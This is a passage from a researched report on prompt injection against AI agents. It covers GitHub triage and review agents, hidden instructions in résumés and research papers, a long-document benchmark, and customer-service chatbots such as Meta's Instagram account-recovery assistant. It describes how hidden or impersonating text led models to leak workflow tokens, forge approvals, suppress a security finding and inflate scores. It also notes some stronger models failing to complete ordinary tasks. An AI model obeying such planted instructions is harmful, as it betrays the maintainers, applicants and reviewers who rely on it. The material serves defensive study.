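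The researchers gave nine models two instructions, placing each once in the description of a pull request and once in the instruction file. Seven models followed both instructions from the file. In ten of those 14 cases, the model did not follow the same instruction when it was in the description. Rewording the instructions made no difference in a smaller test on Claude Sonnet 4.5, where all 20 reworded versions worked from the file and none worked from the description.

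The outsider wrote the same instruction in both conditions, but it carried the owner's authority when it was in the file. Training a model to distrust pull request descriptions doesn't help if the surrounding software labels a stranger's file as trusted. Two of the newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted both instructions even when they came from the file, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed both. Two attacks per model are too few to show that the difference between the two conditions is shrinking in newer models.

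The attacks on reviewers also show that removing credentials is only a partial remedy. In one, the instruction file narrowed the scope of the review, and Claude failed to report a security flaw that it had caught when the file was absent. This attack did not depend on Claude having secrets or shell access. The harm would come later, when a maintainer relied on the review. Limiting the agent to advice kept it from merging code on its own but did not prevent misleading reviews.

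Some defences stopped attacks with little loss of function. The researchers blocked three of the nine attacks that came through pull requests by preventing GitHub's checkout step from leaving its token on the machine, and the agent still completed all five ordinary review tasks. When they also tightened the limits on tools and removed Markdown files, the format of the instruction files, only two attacks still worked, but the agent completed one fewer task. One of the remaining attacks misled the reviewer through the pull request's description, and the other ran up the owner's bill.

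Testing in working repositories mattered too. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark that simulates an agent's tools, predicted that 10 of 14 attack routes that succeeded on GitHub would fail. Its simulated machine did not contain the credentials that a real workflow leaves behind. Isbarov and colleagues note that AgentDojo's designers never meant it to model such machines, but a good score would have falsely reassured a maintainer.

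### Who is responsible

Anthropic told Guan that Claude Code Security Review "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", but it rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity, paid a $100 bounty and blocked the command Guan had used. Guan objected that other commands could do the same job and that a tool should permit only what it needs. Microsoft's later discovery in the Claude Code action supports this argument, because Anthropic had protected the shell there but left open another route to the same key.

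Google accepted the Gemini report and paid $1,337. GitHub first closed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan supplied evidence from the product's code, GitHub reopened the report, described the problem as a known architectural limitation and paid $500.

*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that, at the time of Guan's disclosure, none of the three vendors had published a security advisory or assigned a CVE, the standard public identifier for a vulnerability. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version and might never learn of the problem. Anthropic had instead updated its documentation, which included instructions to run the tool only on trusted pull requests and to require approval for outside contributors.

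The workflow's author is arguably responsible. GitHub withholds secrets from pull requests that come from forks unless a maintainer chooses otherwise, and Cline's maintainers had to change a safe default before strangers could start their agent. The maintainers also gave the agent shell access that issue triage did not need.

But authors can only make good choices about risks they can see. A maintainer who read that the Claude Code action isolates shell commands could not have been expected to know that its file reader was exempt. The vendors have also made mistakes in their own projects. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that researchers from the security company Novee presented attacks in August 2026 on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's agents in the vendors' own repositories. The agents were running in their default configurations, and a single untrusted issue could compromise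 a workflow.

The vendors' responses to Novee went further than their earlier ones. Anthropic issued several patches and eventually assigned a CVE. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, although this could break existing workflows. OpenAI separated the stages of its own workflow and documented the project instruction file as untrusted input. But Underhill notes that other projects with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable.

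A sensible division would make authors responsible for who can start a run and which tools they grant, and vendors responsible for what those tools can reach. Vendors would also have to publish an advisory when a tool reaches further than its documentation implies, because a maintainer who has already installed it has little reason to reread the documentation.

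## What outsiders write to agents on GitHub: a census of 142.7 million items

In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments to measure how often outsiders attempt prompt injection. They found 43 attacks, about one for every 3.3 million items.

### How they counted

The researchers, who work at the security company Radware, collected all 95.1 million public issues and pull requests that people and bots created on GitHub between June and September 2026. They added about 47.6 million items from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to cover comments and earlier months back to August 2025. The archive is incomplete, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% of the issues that the researchers collected themselves.

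The researchers looked for hidden text, which GitHub does not display on the page but an agent usually receives in full. In issues, pull requests and comments, they looked for HTML comments, a standard way of leaving notes in a page's source. They had considered searching for typical injection phrases instead, but in a trial on one month of GitHub content, 116 of the 123 candidates were false alarms, such as ordinary English that happened to match or security reports that quoted an injection.

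Searching for hidden text avoids that problem but misses every injection in visible text, so the count is a lower bound. The census excludes the attack on Cline, for example, because its injection was visible in the issue's title.

Most hidden text has nothing to do with AI, so two language models filtered it before the researchers reviewed the remainder by hand.

| Stage | Items left |
|---|---:|
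| Scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contained hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by a fast model | 34,448 |
| Kept by a stronger model | 13,141 |
| Contained more than template text | 5,251 |
| Confirmed by hand | 2,281 |

Without the hand review, attacks would have looked 24 times as common as they were. The stronger model had labelled 1,019 of the last 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed with only 32 of those labels. They found the other 11 attacks among items that the model had put in a milder category. The number of attacks that the models missed is harder to estimate, because nobody reviewed the items they filtered out.

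### Text that the sender did not write

The largest correction was for project templates. Many projects give contributors a form to fill in, with guidance in hidden comments, and GitHub copies the whole form into each new issue or pull request. If a template contains an instruction for AI agents to identify themselves, every pull request made from it includes that instruction under the contributor's name. Of the 13,141 items that the stronger model kept, 7,890 (60%) contained no hidden text except the project's own template.

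Nakibly and Babo caught these by fetching every version of each project's templates since August 2025. They treated hidden text as template text if the two were the same apart from case, punctuation and spacing, or if one contained the other and the shorter was at least half as long. They also accepted a close match in vocabulary. If *A* and *B* are the sets of words in the two texts, the condition was

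|*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*| ≥ 0.85

so the words they shared had to make up at least 85% of all the different words in either. The researchers chose not to discard text just because it appeared many times, since an attacker might also post the same thing repeatedly. One did.

When an outside contributor uses a project's template, the owner's text appears under the contributor's name. This is the reverse of the problem in the instruction-file experiment by Isbarov and colleagues, where a stranger's text had the owner's authority. The template check still missed 50 items in which outside contributors had posted a project's text, in some cases because the project kept its template somewhere unusual.

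### What the hidden text was for

Of the 2,281 findings, 1,519 (two thirds) came from projects coordinating their own agents. Another 374 steered what an agent wrote, often by telling a team's own AI reviewer which language or tone to use. Defensive instructions made up 345, for example asking contributors' agents to leave a section of the form for a human to fill in, and the remaining 43 were attacks.

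Nakibly and Babo define an attack as hidden text that tries to make another party's agent act against that party's interests. The broad definition of injection, which counts any instruction in data, would include all 2,281. Someone entitled to instruct the agent had approved most of them, so calling them injections would make GitHub look far more hostile than it is.

### The 43 attacks

Thirty-nine of the 43 attacks were in issues, which triage agents read first, and four were in pull requests. The researchers found none in comments, but the sample had so few comments that this is weak evidence that attackers avoid them.

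The most common goal, in 19 cases, was to steal credentials or other secrets. In July 2026, for instance, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report in the repository for Gemini CLI. Hidden text in the report asked the agent that looks for duplicate issues to copy the workflow's token to a place where a later step might reveal it. Another 16 attacks tried to get an agent to do the attacker a favour, and eight tried to forge an agent's verdict. One of the forgeries, in a Microsoft repository, falsely told a triage agent that the issue had already passed review.

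In 24 cases, the text addressed a particular agent that the project ran. Seventeen addressed triage agents, five addressed agents in build and test workflows, and two addressed code review agents. Nine attacks named the agent's tools or output fields, which the attackers must have learned from the project's public workflow files. Two attacks in April targeted the Codex issue labeller.

One account made 11 of the 43 attacks. On 9 June it posted the same issue in 11 of its own repositories, asking any agent that took on the work to promote the account first. Of the other 32 attacks, 24 (75%) addressed one of the project's own agents, and 19 (59%) were in repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or the software company Elastic.

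Some of the attackers may have been researchers. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use to show that an attack worked, and several targeted projects that pay for bug reports. The accounts that still existed had a median age of 2.8 years at the time of the attack, so most were not throwaway accounts. Nakibly and Babo still count such attempts as attacks because the services can receive real secrets. This rule is sensible for measuring what agents face, but it makes the count of 43 a poor estimate of the number of criminals.

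### README files and issues

The researchers also scanned README files, the introductory pages that projects write about themselves. These reverse the roles of writer and reader.

| | README files | Issues and pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | The project's maintainers | Usually anyone with a GitHub account |
| Whose agent reads it | A visitor's | The maintainers' |
| Usual victim of an attack | The visitor | The project |
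| Attacks found | 4 | 43 |

Among the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories, 107 contained hidden text for AI agents, and four of those contained attacks. There were only two distinct attack texts, each found in a repository and a renamed copy of it. One told agents to buy a digital token, and the project's own lead developer had added it. The other told coding agents to carry out a long installation and training run without asking the user to confirm.

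Nakibly and Babo conclude that text written by maintainers rarely contains attacks. The absolute number is small, but four attacks in two million documents is one in 500,000, a higher rate than in issues. The comparison is rough because a project has one main README and may have thousands of issues.

The paper also checks 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories, finds no attacks, and infers that attackers don't operate in obscure new projects. The sample is too small to support this, because at the rate found in popular repositories, it would contain only 0.5 attacks on average.

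There is still good reason to expect more trouble from issues than from READMEs. A stranger who attacks through an issue has much less to lose than a maintainer who attacks through a README, because the maintainer is targeting the project's own users and may lose them. The agent reading the issue may also hold the project's credentials.

### The open web

Nakibly and Babo compare their 16 findings per million items with roughly 13 per million pages on the open web. The web figure comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* by Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), who searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known phrases and confirmed about 15,300 injections. But 3,312 of those injections came from two other search services, not from the 1.2 billion addresses. Without them, the count is 12,075, or about 10 per million.

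The similar rates are partly a coincidence, because the two studies counted different things. Khodayari and colleagues included visible text, but could find only wording close to the phrases on their list. The GitHub census covered only hidden text, but with any wording, and most of what it found was friendly.

Web pages also resemble READMEs more than issues, in that the owners wrote most of the injections. Site operators wrote 80.6% of those found on the 1.2 billion pages. Another 17.6% came from people supplying content such as job advertisements, and only 1.8%, or 220 injections, came from users posting comments. Most of the site operators wanted to disrupt, restrict or detect the AI systems reading their pages. Only 13 of the full set of 15,387 injections were attempts to extract secrets or hidden instructions, compared with 19 of the 43 attacks on GitHub. This is probably because agents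 on GitHub more often have something worth stealing, although a search for known phrases may also miss carefully tailored attacks.

Google reported similar findings for the web in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, the same public archive of web pages, and found mostly pranks, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few attempts at data theft were unsophisticated. Google saw a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, but it published neither the number of cases nor a rate, so the increase could be from a very small base. It expects attacks to grow as agents become more valuable targets and attackers automate their work.

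### Replaying the attacks

Nakibly and Babo tested whether the GitHub attacks might work by giving each one to five models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 from Anthropic, and GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra from OpenAI. Each model acted as the kind of agent the attack targeted. It could call tools to run a command, read a file, add a label or post a comment, but the tools were mock-ups that only recorded the calls.

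Four of the five models never complied. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest, complied fully with 7 of the 43 attacks and partly with 1, or 19% in total. It complied at least partly with 7 of the 17 attacks aimed at triage agents, or 41%. The second figure is more useful to a maintainer choosing a model to label issues. Small models are an obvious choice for that job because the agent runs on every new issue and each run costs money.

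Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections and also found that small models were more likely to follow them. When the page was reduced to plain text, small models followed the injection in 8% of runs, compared with 2.4% to 3.4% for the groups of larger models. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway.

The stronger models in the GitHub replay sometimes resisted by not doing the job. Opus returned no answer for 22 of the 43 items and Sonnet for 16, so in those runs the agent would have failed to label the issue or review the code. Some of the refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text.

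Each model gave only one response per attack. A model that complied with none of the 43 attacks could still have a true compliance rate of up to about 8% (95% confidence interval), and the 11 near-identical issues from one account provide less evidence than 11 independent attacks would. For attacks that needed several steps, the researchers could judge only the first. Their prompts only approximated the real projects' prompts, and Isbarov and colleagues had to run live GitHub workflows to capture details that simulated tools leave out.

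These simplifications can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Luna followed both attacks on the Codex labeller. In one, it tried to contact an outside server, but the real workflow's sandbox would probably have blocked the attempt.

When the researchers removed the HTML comments, no model complied with any attack. They take this as confirmation that such a filter works, but their method guaranteed this result because every attack was inside an HTML comment, and they counted an action as compliance only if the model did not also take it with the comment removed. The filter would not remove an instruction in the visible part of an issue.

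### Why attempts can be rare and exposure high

The overall rate of one attack in 3.3 million items is an average over all of public GitHub, including a vast number of projects with no agent to attack. The rate was much higher in the Gemini CLI repository, which received four of the 43 attacks. GitHub numbers a project's issues and pull requests in sequence, and the last of the four was number 28,901, so at least one in about 7,200 of that project's items was an attack, more than 400 times the overall rate.

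The census also measures only what people have done so far, whereas exposure depends on what would happen if someone tried an attack. Cline's triage agent was exposed for more than a month before anyone is known to have attacked it, and then a single issue was probably enough. The rates that vendors publish from their own tests are limited too, because they measure only how often an injection works once it has arrived.

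Attempts could become more common quickly, because opening an issue is free and attackers can read the workflow files first. People also try more often when they benefit directly from success. About 1% of résumés contain hidden injections, according to a study that Nakibly and Babo cite. Attacks on GitHub showed no clear trend over the four months of the crawl, with monthly counts of 15, 5, 8 and 4.

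On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. The account that posted the 11 identical issues had removed seven of them, and only one of the targeted projects had deleted the issue. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent searching for duplicates could still read it months later.

### Markers that anyone can imitate

Hidden messages between a project's own agents are growing much faster than attacks. Their rate rose from 1.9 per million new issues and pull requests in June to 10.1 in September, and the number of projects in the crawl that used them rose from 11 to 69. The true volume is probably much larger, since almost half of the messages the researchers found were in comments.

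In one project, several agents share a list of issues. To claim an issue, an agent posts a hidden marker, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. If another agent's claim came first, it leaves the issue alone. Other markers hand work over, store information or give instructions to a reviewer. An AI model reads the marker in about two thirds of cases, and an ordinary script reads it in the rest.

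Project insiders wrote 94% of these messages, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. But a marker is plain text in a public thread, so anyone who can comment can type one in the same format. In ten projects, the researchers found 47 markers that record an approval, a change's readiness to merge or a skipped check. If the software reading them doesn't check who posted them, a stranger could give the project's agents false information with the apparent authority of a colleague.

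Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the projects make that check, and they saw no attack that copied a genuine marker. The forged note in Microsoft's repository used a format the attacker had made up. Some projects may have this weakness, but nobody yet knows how many.

### Filtering by author

GitHub removes all hidden comments before they reach its Copilot cloud agent, which writes code for issues assigned to it. Other operators could do the same, but the filter would also delete the markers, reviewer settings and defensive notices that make up 98% of the findings. Nakibly and Babo instead recommend filtering by author, which means removing hidden text written by outsiders and keeping hidden text written by the project's own members and bots. They also advise checking who wrote a marker before acting on it, and granting permission only through a label or status that only maintainers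 can set.

GitHub has built a broader version into Agentic Workflows, its system for running AI agents in GitHub Actions. According to GitHub, software between the agent and GitHub assigns each item a trust level, based mainly on the author's relationship to the project and whether a maintainer has merged the content. The software withholds items below the level the workflow requires. In public repositories, it admits content from owners, members and collaborators by default but withholds most issues and comments from outsiders. A maintainer can let a particular issue through by adding an approved label.

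GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* argues that filtering input by its author's relationship to the project is more dependable than judging its content, because attackers can keep rewording an injection until it passes.

Triage agents are hard to restrict because they have to read what strangers write. GitHub suggests a lower level for them that allows past contributors but excludes accounts with no association with the project. That setting would have blocked at least 29 of the 30 attacks that did not come from a repository owner's account, but it would also block an ordinary user reporting a bug for the first time. Nakibly and Babo's narrower rule fits triage better because the agent could still read the visible report. However, an injection in the title, like the one used against Cline, would get through.

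The other 13 attacks came from repository owners' accounts, so a filter that trusts owners would have let them through. Eleven of them were the identical issues aimed at visiting agents. A repository's owner has no authority over a visitor's agent, so that agent needs to judge authors by their relationship to the visitor.

Relayed messages are another difficulty because the account that posts a message may not belong to the person who wrote it. In one attack, a user of a small game bot on the chat service Discord requested a feature that included a secret benefit for that user. The bot filed its users' requests as GitHub issues, and a coding agent then implemented them. Checking the account that opened the issue would identify only the bot, and only the bot's own records could show which user had written the text.

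## Résumés and papers: documents written by the party being judged

When a company uses a language model to screen a résumé, or a reviewer asks one to assess a research paper, the applicant or the paper's authors have written nearly all of the document and gain from a favourable verdict. The model may have no tools.

### When the verdict is the harm

The worst outcomes on GitHub happened because of what an agent could access, such as a shared cache or a publishing credential. A model that reads a paper and returns a score can't run commands and has almost nothing to leak. A successful injection makes it return the wrong score, which may lead someone to reject a better paper or interview a weaker candidate. Some attacks in the GitHub census had the same aim.

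Removing the model's tools doesn't help, because the operator still needs a verdict from it, and an injection can change that verdict. Restricting the output doesn't help much either. A screening model that can only answer "qualified" or "not qualified" can still be manipulated into answering "qualified", which matters more than a wrong label on an issue.

The remaining safeguard is the person who reads the output, and that person may not see the text the model received. In *prompt injection*, a collection of Techdirt posts, Masnick and Moody quote the Louisiana judge Scott Schlegel, who warned that the adversarial system is in trouble if one party can give the court's software for summarising filings guidance that the judge never sees. LawFuel's *Is This Hidden AI Prompt a New Problem for Lawyers?* (2026) reports that by August 2026 a Connecticut court had sanctioned a self-represented litigant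 for hiding instructions to AI tools.

### Hidden text in 196,682 résumés

The largest count of such attempts comes from hiring. For *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment platform that collaborated on the study. One set of 83,277 came from a product that matches candidates to jobs and covered July 2024 to November 2025. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

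Their detector works in two stages. Software first checks how each piece of text looks on the page and flags anything a person probably couldn't see. It finds such text in about 2% of résumés. A language model then judges whether each flagged excerpt is an attempt to influence screening or an accident, such as a fragment of a watermark.

The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, 1.19% of the first set and 0.91% of the second. To check it, the researchers ran a slower detector on 62,029 résumés from the first set and reviewed samples by hand. They estimated that 86.1% of the main detector's flags were correct.

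Zhang and colleagues call their figure of roughly 1% a conservative lower bound, but their main detector made errors in both directions. It flagged 793 of the 62,029 résumés, about 683 of them correctly, and missed 41 that the slower detector found. The corrected total of 724 is 1.17% of the sample, slightly less than the 1.28% that the main detector flagged. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detectors had passed, but a sample that small can't rule out a miss rate of almost 4%, which would make the true total several times higher.

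More than 90% of the flagged résumés contained no instruction. Instead, applicants hid lists of skills, requirements copied from job advertisements, or extra experience and credentials. The study calls this data injection. If prompt injection means only unauthorised instructions, the study's percentages imply that about 139 résumés contained it, or one in 1,400.

Hidden keywords also predate screening by language models. Between 0.6% and 0.8% of the résumés in the employers' set already had them from 2019 to 2023, when applicants were presumably trying to fool ordinary keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% by the second half of 2025. Kingery (2026), in the Duke University article *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, says the practice is accelerating and mentions a sevenfold rise between July 2024 and November 2025, which probably refers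 to the estimated number of such résumés. Their share in the candidate-matching set fell from around 1.5% to 1.0% over the same period, so the growth came from a larger volume of résumés.

Detectors that look for suspicious wording did badly on résumés. In a test set of 10,000, two detectors caught only 7% and 5% of the hidden injections. A third caught 87%, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged contained one. A hidden list of skills is worded just like a visible one, so the useful clue is that a person can't see it.

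None of this shows that the hidden text worked. Zhang and colleagues had no records of hiring decisions and chose not to test live screening systems, to avoid harming applicants. Kingery reports that people make all of hireEZ's final screening decisions, and that some applicants may have used a template without knowing what it contained.

*Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (Akdemir and Levy, 2025) presents résumés seen at the job site Indeed whose content could lead a model to overestimate the candidate. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports controlled experiments with self-promotional text that added no new qualifications. The text reliably raised a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it. The advantage shrank as more candidates used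 the text and collapsed once its use was widespread. When candidates differed in quality, the text had less effect on average but occasionally lifted a weaker candidate above a stronger one.

If only about 1% of applicants hide text, those who do are close to the conditions in which Baxi and colleagues found that manipulation benefits the manipulator most. Other applicants rank lower as a result and can't tell why.

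### Hidden instructions in research papers

Prompt injections in research papers have mostly been explicit instructions. In July 2025, Nikkei found 17 papers from 14 universities in eight countries that contained hidden requests for a favourable AI review, The Japan Times reported. Most were in computer science, and all were on arXiv, a preprint server where authors post papers publicly, often before peer review.

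*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 manuscripts with hidden prompts on one preprint site. Many of the prompts had identical wording, which suggests that authors were copying one another. Lin found no cases on four other preprint sites or in published journal papers, but authors could have included an instruction in the version they submitted for review and removed it before posting the paper.

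In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) described an instruction that the researcher Nick Brown had found inside a figure in a preprint. The journal version of that paper did not contain it. Another paper, in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*, was published with its hidden text still in place. Taylor & Francis retracted it for breaching editorial policies, according to Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026).

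Some authors defended their instructions as traps for reviewers who break rules against using AI. Lin points out that a real trap would expose the reviewer without benefiting the author, but these instructions all asked for praise. The machine learning conference ICML also rejected this defence in a 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025). ICML compared the practice to offering a bribe, which is misconduct even if the reviewer is not supposed to accept one.

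Conferences then wrote specific rules. ICLR, another machine learning conference, treats a hidden instruction that produces a favourable AI review as collusion between the author and the reviewer, and an unsuccessful attempt as a violation by the author. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* lets the organisers reject every submission by any author of the offending paper, even if some of its authors didn't know about the injection. It is still unclear how often authors try this. ICLR (2026) reported 779 rejections for procedural and content violations of all kinds, but gave no separate figure for hidden instructions.

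### Conferences that set their own traps

ICML's organisers also hid instructions in every submitted paper, telling a model to include two randomly chosen phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). The chance of picking any particular pair was below one in ten billion, so a review containing both phrases was strong evidence that the reviewer had used a model.

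The organisers enforced this only against reviewers who had agreed not to use AI. They caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people. The conference required many authors to review other papers in return for submitting their own, and the organisers rejected 497 papers because their designated reviewers had broken the agreement.

Those 795 reviews are good evidence that hidden text in a paper can pass through a model into a real review. In the organisers' tests, most leading models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. But adding a harmless phrase doesn't conflict with writing an honest review, so a model might add the phrase and still refuse to inflate a score.

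The NeurIPS conference used the same approach in 2026, and it caused confusion about who had written the hidden text. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the reviewer Sören Auer found the text, assumed the authors had written it and rejected their paper. He reversed the decision after finding similar text in a second paper. The organisers had the authority to check on reviewers, but they had inserted their text into papers that carried other people's names.

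### Whether injections raise scores

Tests of reviewing models need a baseline without injections, because some models review papers favorably anyway. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple injections could raise acceptance rates to 100%, but many models already accepted more than 95% of papers without one. In a small test in *Publish to Perish* (2025), an instruction found in real papers had no clear effect on GPT-4o. Both test papers had been rejected by ICLR, but the model rated them very highly with or without the instruction.

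Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *This is an Excellent Paper*, left more room for scores to rise by telling models to grade on a scale anchored near the middle. They ran about 40,000 trials on 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers. Injections had almost no effect on Claude Opus 4.5 and no practically meaningful effect on GPT-5.2. Injections at the beginning or in the middle of the longer papers raised Gemini 3 Pro's scores by more than 10 percentage points. Injections raised the smaller GPT-4o mini's scores by nearly 20 points on average.

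The three leading models mentioned the injection in 1.4% of trials, so an employer or editor using one of them would rarely learn that a document contained hidden instructions, even when the model didn't follow them.

### LongPIBench

The results are more worrying in *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around long documents. It tested paper review, résumé screening, code review and email summaries, using 100 synthetic cases for each task as well as real documents. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a paper 8 or 9 out of 9, judged a candidate qualified, approved a code change, or put the attacker's link in an email summary.

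The main comparison covers six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are well behind current models. The table shows results on the synthetic cases for GPT-4.1 and the default model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is one of the small ones. The "combined" attack uses several well-known kinds of injection together. The "impersonation" attack is written as if it came from someone with authority over the task, such as the conference's organisers.

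| Task | Llama, no attack | Llama, combined | Llama, impersonation | GPT-4.1, combined | GPT-4.1, impersonation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Paper review | 3% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 79% |
| Résumé screening | 7% | 100% | 100% | 29% | 98% |
| Code review | 13% | 33% | 87% | 41% | 86% |
| Email summary | 0% | 25% | 70% | 2% | 68% |

Some of the code review successes would have happened anyway, since Llama approved 13% of the changes without an injection and GPT-4.1 approved 27%. The results on synthetic résumés may also overstate the danger, because the combined attack succeeded on only 40% of real résumés, though it succeeded on all the real papers.

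Liu and colleagues also tried the impersonation attack on GPT-5.6, a much newer model. It succeeded in an average of 61% of cases across the four tasks, while the same outcome occurred in 8% without an attack. This is hard to reconcile with the resistance that Wanjura and colleagues found in GPT-5.2. One possible reason is that Wanjura and colleagues' injections demanded full marks, whereas the impersonation attack was written as if on behalf of the people running the review. Also, one study measured the change in average score and the other measured whether a threshold was crossed, and they had no models in common.

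All the main tests of defences used small models. One was MetaSecAlign 8B, a version of the default Llama model that its developers trained to ignore instructions in data. Attacks on it succeeded at most 1% of the time on three benchmarks with short inputs, but on LongPIBench the impersonation attack succeeded in 100% of paper reviews and résumé screenings, 71% of code reviews and 40% of email summaries. Liu and colleagues did not test the larger 70B version and say it may do better.

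Another defence tries to find the injected passage and delete it before the model reads the document. It did better, but the attack still succeeded in 56% of paper reviews and 32% of résumé screenings. Most of the detectors in the study either flagged nearly every clean document or missed nearly every injection.

### A few words in a document the author controls

LongPIBench includes one experiment that bears directly on share of input. The researchers varied how much of the paper the model received and kept the paper, attack and model the same.

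| Text the model received | Success with no defence | Success against MetaSecAlign 8B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstract | 92% | 0% |
| Abstract and two sections | 93% | 2% |
| Full paper | 98% | 78% |

The last row appears to contain averages across all four tasks, and the study's separate results for paper review are 100% in both columns. In both sets of figures, surrounding the injection with more text did not protect the undefended model and made the defence much less effective. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra text may dilute the signal the defence relies on, or that the injection's position may matter, but did not test either explanation.

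The injected impersonation message for paper review is about 130 words long, which would be 1.3% of a 10,000-word paper. But the outside party, here the authors, wrote the rest of the paper too. If the operator's instructions took up 200 words, the authors would have written 98% of what the model read.

The 98% figure is the better guide to exposure here, because authors can choose where to put an injection and write everything around it to support it. The model also has little independent evidence to check their account against, whereas an agent handling a bug report can at least compare it with the project's code. LongPIBench doesn't isolate this advantage, because it never keeps the injection the same while changing who wrote the surrounding text.

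Authors can raise AI review scores even without an injection. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, did so by rewording only the abstract, without changing the science or knowing which model would review the paper. The strongest version succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than 50% of the time when the original AI review had recommended rejection. It raised ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini. Each paper took about five minutes and cost $1.

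Comparing the visible page with the text a model receives would catch the hidden instructions and keywords, but not a persuasive abstract that everyone can see. The AI conference AAAI instead limits the model's role. Since its 2026 meeting, every submission has received an AI review alongside the human ones, but Lin notes that the AI reviews contain no scores. Authors therefore can't manipulate the model into raising a score, although a flattering AI review could still sway the people who make the decision.

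## Customer service chatbots: the outsider holds the conversation

The outside party in a customer service chat is the user, so an injection they type is a direct prompt injection. The user reads every reply, can adjust the next message accordingly and can start a new conversation if an attempt fails. A job applicant, by contrast, submits one résumé and rarely learns how a model assessed it.

The customer writes everything in the conversation except the chatbot's replies, but this can still be a modest share of the model's input. Suppose the customer has typed 200 words, the operator's instructions are another 200 words and the software adds a 450-word help page. The customer has then written 24% of the text, not counting the chatbot's replies. The customer has more control than that figure suggests, because their questions also determine which help page the software retrieves and how the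 chatbot replies.

### What a customer gains by taking over a chatbot

If a chatbot can only read public help pages, a customer who takes complete control of it gains access only to information that is already public. Microsoft applies this reasoning to bug reports about its Copilot assistants. It says it typically pays no bounty for injections that have no security impact on anyone except the attacker, or for attempts to extract the system prompt.

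The train operator Eurostar had a chatbot with few functions to misuse. *Eurostar's Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that Ross Donald of the security company Pen Test Partners got past its content filter and made it reveal its system prompt. His injections exposed no other customer's data.

Even so, one design flaw could have extended the harm to other people. The website treated the model's replies as web page code, so an injected reply could run a script in the browser. Donald's test used Donald's own browser, but the server also accepted made-up conversation identifiers, which might have let one person's injected reply appear in another person's chat. Donald did not test that possibility, and Eurostar fixed the flaws before Pen Test Partners published them.

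A similar flaw in Lenovo's support chatbot had more serious consequences. According to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025), researchers showed that an attacker could use the chatbot to steal session cookies, which keep people logged in to a website, and possibly get into company systems. Lenovo has since fixed the flaw. The damage came from how other software handled the chatbot's output, so the attack worked even if the chatbot had no permission to change accounts.

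### Acting on a claimed identity

The risk also grows when a chatbot can change accounts, because the system must then check whose account the customer may change. Willing (2026), in *When AI Agents Take Actions*, points out that older chatbots passed requests for such changes to human staff, who decided whether to authorise them. Newer agents issue refunds and change account details themselves.

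Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram helped people recover their accounts. For about six weeks, attackers exploited it by asking it to send the code for someone else's account to their own email address. The breach began on 17 April 2026, was discovered on 31 May and affected 20,225 people, according to the filing in the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). SecurityWeek describes the accounts as potentially affected, so the attackers may have taken over fewer. The attackers said the method failed on accounts with a second login step, according to Krebs on Security's *Hackers Used Meta’s AI Support Bot to Seize Instagram Accounts* (2026).

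In its breach notice, quoted in this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, Meta said the tool itself "functioned as intended" and blamed separate code that failed to check whether the email address provided matched the one on the account. This puts the fault in the right place, because a model can't tell from a conversation who owns an account, so the code that sends the reset link has to check. Whether this was prompt injection is debatable, since the attackers asked for a service that Meta had built the assistant to provide. Meta disabled the chatbot and removed the code that let it reset accounts.

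### The Intigriti research

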